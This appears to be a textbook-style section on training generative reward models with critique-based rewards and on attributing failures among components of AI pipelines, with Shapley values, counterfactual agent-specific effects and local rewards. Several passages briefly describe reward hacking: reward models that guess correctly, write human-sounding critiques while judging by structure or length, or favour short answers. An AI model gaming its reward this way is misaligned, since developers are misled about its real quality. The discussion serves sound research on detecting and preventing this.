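Many newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train these *generative reward models* by rewarding the right choice. This is a weak test of the critique, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If a model finds the decisive flaw in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it chooses correctly $60 + 20 = 80\%$ of the time. A quarter of those correct choices are lucky guesses, which training rewards as much as the others.

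*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by models with critiques by people. When a model's verdict was right, its critique was still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with bad reasoning, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right number.

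One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human critic also chose the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. An answering model trained on the reward model's preferences could learn that structure matters and accuracy doesn't. Checking only the reward model's verdict would miss this problem, because it chose the right answer.

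Wang and colleagues therefore reward a generative reward model as follows:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda S & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the critique's main points are similar enough to those of a human critique, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is at most 1, so a good critique can at most double the reward. A wrong verdict receives no reward however good the critique sounds, which removes one opportunity for reward hacking.

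Another language model measures the similarity. In a small test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly 91.8% of the time when it compared a critique's main points with a person's, and 73.5% of the time with the simpler method of asking it directly whether the critique was correct. Training with this reward improved the verdicts as well as the critiques. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the reward where no human critique was available, and kept updating it as the critiques being scored changed.

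Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made the feedback more detailed. They used 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred answer. One model learns to list the points that a good critique should cover, and another marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. With $n_1$ matched, $n_2$ missing and $n_3$ incorrect points, a critique scores

$$\frac{2n_1}{2n_1 + n_2 + 2n_3}$$

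A critique with three matched points and two missing ones scores $6/8 = 0.75$. If it gets those two points wrong instead of omitting them, it scores $6/10 = 0.60$, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the score counts only if the verdict is right. When every attempt at a comparison gives the wrong verdict, all the rewards are zero and the reward model has nothing to learn from. The system then shows it which points it missed and lets it try again, without revealing the right verdict.

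The resulting reward models outperformed both those trained on verdicts alone and those trained with Wang and colleagues' method on all seven benchmarks. These benchmarks test the judging model, so a better score doesn't guarantee a better answering model. Both methods take the human critique as the standard, so a reward model trained with either can miss what the person missed. A reward model could also learn to write the critique a person would write while still choosing answers by their structure or length. A developer could check for this by removing the flaw named in the critique and seeing whether the verdict changes.

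## Working out which part caused a failure

Removing a flaw from an answer to see whether the verdict changes tests one part of a system. Engineers can test every part this way, by replacing its output and measuring the final result again. Reading the records of a failure takes less work but is much less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents passed work to one another. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

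### Repairing a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of experiment on a system with three components that captions photos. A *visual detector* lists words for what it finds in the photo, each with a confidence score. A *language model* turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photo. A *reranker* then compares the sentences with the photo and picks one.

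The researchers had no better components to try, so they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to produce the output that better components would have produced. The workers corrected the detector's word list, marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put the repaired output back into the system, ran the remaining steps, and asked workers to rate the new captions. These are the results for 1,000 photos:

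| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Even perfect reranking has a limit, though, because for 19.2% of the photos most workers found no good caption among the ten. The table shows how much each component could contribute if it were nearly perfect, but not how hard such a component would be to build.

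The people in this experiment stand in for better components. They aren't part of the captioning system, which runs without anyone in the middle.

### Errors that depend on each other

The system captioned one photo "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed one with a low confidence of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake, so it isn't clear which one to blame. Nushi and colleagues call this *entanglement*.

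Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, attribute the difficulty of working out which part caused a failure to a lack of specifications. In a program that computes taxes, each step has one right output for any input, so an engineer can find the step that went wrong. Nobody can specify which sentences a language model should produce from a faulty list of words. Some models also learn to compensate for common mistakes in their input.

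A repair can therefore make the result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call *non-monotonic* error. In one case, the detector listed a computer that wasn't in the photo, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on it. After workers removed the computer, the list still included glasses. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the new caption included a nonexistent person wearing them. (A correct edit can make a concept bottleneck model's prediction worse too.) Across all 1,000 photos, correcting only the detector's activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven photos that could be due to chance.

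Retraining the later model doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a driving system in which one model estimates depth from two cameras and others use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They reduced the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors, but a car detector's score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, probably because the new depth model was better at short range and worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

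A new depth model lowered the score of a downstream pedestrian detector from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the test covered only people within 20 metres. The detector had trained on people at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. The researchers fixed this by changing the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby people, the new depth model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

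### A person who covers for the first model

A person between two models can also compensate for upstream errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers use a computed risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

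The researchers recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Workers' decisions followed the correct score, which they had never seen, more closely than the score on the screen. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They could still rely on the call itself and the county's records.

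For the highest-risk cases, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed. An engineer who looked only at the decisions in these cases would conclude that the tool was fine, and a test of the repaired tool would find no improvement. The fault may still have cost the workers time, which the decisions don't record. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so the same fault could do more harm once newer staff replace them. (The evidence is observational. Nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, and the affected cases may have differed in other ways.)

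People also adjust to the errors a model usually makes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that users gradually learn when to trust an AI system, and that an update should stay compatible with what they have learned. If a more accurate model makes its mistakes in new places, users will at first trust it in the wrong cases. Their outdated habits would then lower the new model's results in a first-week test, so the test needs to separate practice from tuning, as in the exoskeleton study.

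Nushi and colleagues' basic method still works with a person in the middle. Tests of a new downstream module can use recorded responses, but each test of a new upstream module needs responses from new customers.

### Two changes that only work together

Suppose the repair service builds new versions of both modules. The new upstream module shows a photo of the machine with numbered parts, and the new downstream module is designed to read those numbers. The service tries all four combinations of old and new modules and records how often the right part ends up in the van.

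| | Old downstream module | New downstream module |
|---|---|---|
| **Old upstream module** | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **New upstream module** | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the service tests the new upstream and downstream modules one at a time, it will reject both. The upstream module alone lowers the success rate by 0.10 and the downstream module alone lowers it by 0.05, but together they raise it by 0.10.

To divide that gain between the modules, the service can average over the order in which it replaces them. If the upstream module goes first, it changes the rate from 0.80 to 0.70. If it goes second, it changes the rate from 0.75 to 0.90. Its credit is the average of the two changes:

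$$\frac{-0.10 + 0.15}{2} = 0.025$$

For the downstream module, the changes are $-0.05$ when it goes first and $+0.20$ when it goes second, so its credit is the average, 0.075. The two modules' credits add up to the full gain of 0.10.

This average is the *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games. With $n$ modules, let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the modules in the set $S$ are new and the rest are old. Module $i$ then gets the credit

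$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the modules in $S$ come before $i$.

With two modules, the formula credits each one with its effect alone plus half of the *interaction*, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Here the interaction is $0.10 - (-0.10 - 0.05) = 0.25$, so the upstream module's credit is $-0.10 + 0.125 = 0.025$. A positive credit is no reason to release a module by itself, because releasing only the new upstream module would still mean ten fewer successes in every hundred jobs.

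### How many people the tests need

About 200 customers are enough for the service to decide whether to release both modules. With 100 on the old pair and 100 on the new, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, half the true gain, so the estimate has the right sign about 98 times in 100.

Dividing the credit takes far more. With $N$ customers for each of the four combinations, the variance of either module's credit is

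$$\frac{0.16 + 0.21 + 0.1875 + 0.09}{4N} = \frac{0.161875}{N}$$

where each number in the sum is a success rate times the corresponding failure rate. To reach the same relative precision, the downstream module's credit of 0.075 takes 116 customers per combination, or 464 in total. The upstream module's credit of 0.025 takes 1,036 per combination, or 4,144 in total. Running each recorded response through both downstream modules can save up to about half of these customers.

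Each added module doubles the number of combinations, so three modules have eight. Nushi and colleagues reported results for five of the eight combinations in their captioning system, which isn't enough to compute Shapley values. At most, one complete set of repairs and ratings took nearly 80,000 small judgements and cost $1,850. The team could reuse the same 1,000 photos for every combination, but a customer who has already answered one question about a broken machine will probably respond differently to the next.

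### The part of an effect that goes through the clinician

These tests compare averages. After a particular failure, people may also want to know what would have happened in that case if a model had acted differently, and how much of the difference would have come from a person's reaction. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a way to measure this and tests it on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

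Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have lived if the AI had recommended E. Perhaps E is the better treatment. Or perhaps the clinician would have overridden E with something better still. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing three versions of the case:

1. In the actual version, the AI recommends C and the patient dies.
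2. In the second, the AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician react to whatever follows.
3. In the third, the AI again recommends C and repeats its actual later recommendations, but the clinician takes the actions from version 2. The patient's condition changes in response to these treatments.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the chance of survival in version 3 minus survival in version 1, which is zero here. If the effect is large, the clinician's different behaviour would have been enough to save the patient, even with the AI's original recommendation. In general, let $\tau$ be the record of what happened, $A$ the action in question, $a$ its alternative and $N$ the set of agents allowed to react. The *agent-specific effect* on an outcome $y$ is

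$$\text{ASE}^{N}_{a}(y\mid\tau) = P\big(y_{\tau(A)}\mid \tau\big)_{M^{do(I)}} - P(y\mid\tau)_M$$

$M$ is a causal model of the case. The subscript $\tau(A)$ means the original action stays in place. Under $do(I)$, the agents in $N$ act as they would have after $a$, while all other agents repeat their recorded actions.

In failed treatments, the researchers found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The clinician's trust in the AI ranged from 0 (overrides often) to 1 (never overrides). At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions they selected had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, blaming the death entirely on the AI's choice of treatment would be misleading. The effect fell to zero at full trust, as it should, because that clinician never overrides the AI. An older measure, which follows fixed paths through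 the causal diagram, could give a positive effect even at full trust.

### What the causal model has to assume

No amount of data shows directly whether a patient who died would have survived with a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients would survive with treatment C and half would survive with treatment E. The same patients might survive with either treatment, or E might save exactly those whom C would not. A randomised trial would give the same results in both situations. But for a patient who died after C, the chance of surviving with E is zero in the first situation and 100% in the second.

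Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Each variable has its own random input, and they order the variable's possible values, such as death before survival. They then assume that a higher random input never moves the variable to an earlier value, whatever the circumstances. In the example, this assumption selects the first situation, in which the same patients survive with either treatment.

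They also assume that the random inputs are independent of one another. This assumption fails if something unrecorded, such as how weak a patient looks, affects both the decision and the outcome. The same problem arises when a clinic learns a routing rule from past decisions.

In a separate simulation with a known causal model, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. But the main trends in the sepsis results held for five other randomly chosen sets of orders, which is reassuring, although the simulated clinician lacked the private information a real one would have.

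### Dividing the effect further

Triantafyllou and colleagues' *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's total effect into a part that goes through later decisions and a part that goes through the patient's condition. In one case where treatment failed, it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. The chance would have been 37.4% if the patient had received the original treatment at step 10 but the AI and the clinician had then acted as though vasopressors had been given. Later decisions therefore account for 37.4 points, or 45.6% of the effect, and the change in the patient's condition accounts for the other 44.6 points.

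The researchers divide the 37.4 points between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, because its shares always add up to the total. When they measured the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects separately across 8,728 alternative actions, the two didn't add up to the total, with discrepancies of up to 95%. In this case, the AI's Shapley share is the larger one. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's reactions should get only 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10.

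Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that people can get more blame under the Shapley value simply because they contribute more. For systems in which an AI passes uncertain cases to a person, they ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking for help are responsible. If so, the person is responsible when the AI asked for help, and the AI and the rule's designer are responsible when it didn't.

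This may be a fairer way to assign blame, but it is less useful for training because it doesn't estimate how much changing either part would improve the result. Sometimes neither part needs retraining. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals trace whether the risk entered at the AI's output, the user's interpretation or the action, since the remedy may be a different display or an extra check.

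### A reward for each component

Once a developer has estimated each part's contribution, they can train on that estimate instead of one reward shared by all the parts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents on rewards based on Shapley values. *AEL* (2026) describes an agent with three modules (a planner, tools and a memory) and a way to compute Shapley values from all eight combinations of them. Its main version avoids this computation by giving each module a third of the credit, which can't distinguish a good module from a bad one.

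A method that takes less computation is to remove one agent's message and rerun whatever comes after it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this idea because Shapley values are often too slow to compute. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the method is defined for a chain of two agents and prompts the second one again without the first one's message. This doesn't work with a person, who can't respond as if they had never read the message.

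Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, reduce the number of reruns by learning a *local reward* for each component, which predicts how its output will affect the final result. To get training data, their program does the following:

1. It runs the system up to the component and samples two different outputs.
2. It runs the rest of the system several times from each output and averages the final results.
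3. It labels the output with the higher average as the better one.

The local reward learns from these pairs with the same loss as a reward model trained on human preferences. Let $r_k$ be the local reward of component $k$, $x_k$ its input, $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$ two possible outputs, and $R$ the final result. The aim is that

$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R\mid y_k^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R\mid y_k^-]$$

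Each component then trains on its own local reward. A change to one component can make the other components' rewards inaccurate, so the program keeps updating them with small amounts of new data.

Optimas beat the best competing method by an average of 11.92% across five systems, including one for medical questions and one for product recommendations. Its local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 77.96% of the time. GPT-4o, which received 20 examples and judged the outputs directly, was right 49.52% of the time, no better than guessing. How plausible an intermediate output looks is evidently a poor guide to the final result. On the recommendation task, the score-function estimator reached 21.9% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for Optimas, and needed more than three times as much data.

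A local reward also inherits the faults of the final measure. On one question-answering task, where the score depended on how many words matched a reference answer, the local reward came to favour short answers.

None of these systems had a person in the middle. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system on average, and collecting 710 human responses would be feasible. But people's responses would make the labels much noisier. If one message leads to success 80% of the time and another 70%, and one customer sees each, the better message wins 24% of the comparisons, loses 14% and ties the rest. The local reward can average out some of this noise, but it would need more pairs to do so.

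Before training on any such reward, a developer should check that a model was at fault. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, replays failed cases while changing the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it labels the cause as unknown or lists several. This prevents training from teaching the model to work around a broken tool.

Optimas keeps a change only if it improves the whole system's result on a small set of test cases. This guards against harmful changes, but the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where changing any one component alone would not help. The repair service's two old modules are at such a point. Optimas would test each new module on its own, reject it, and stay at a success rate of 0.80. Testing both together with about 200 customers would probably reveal the improvement to 0.90.
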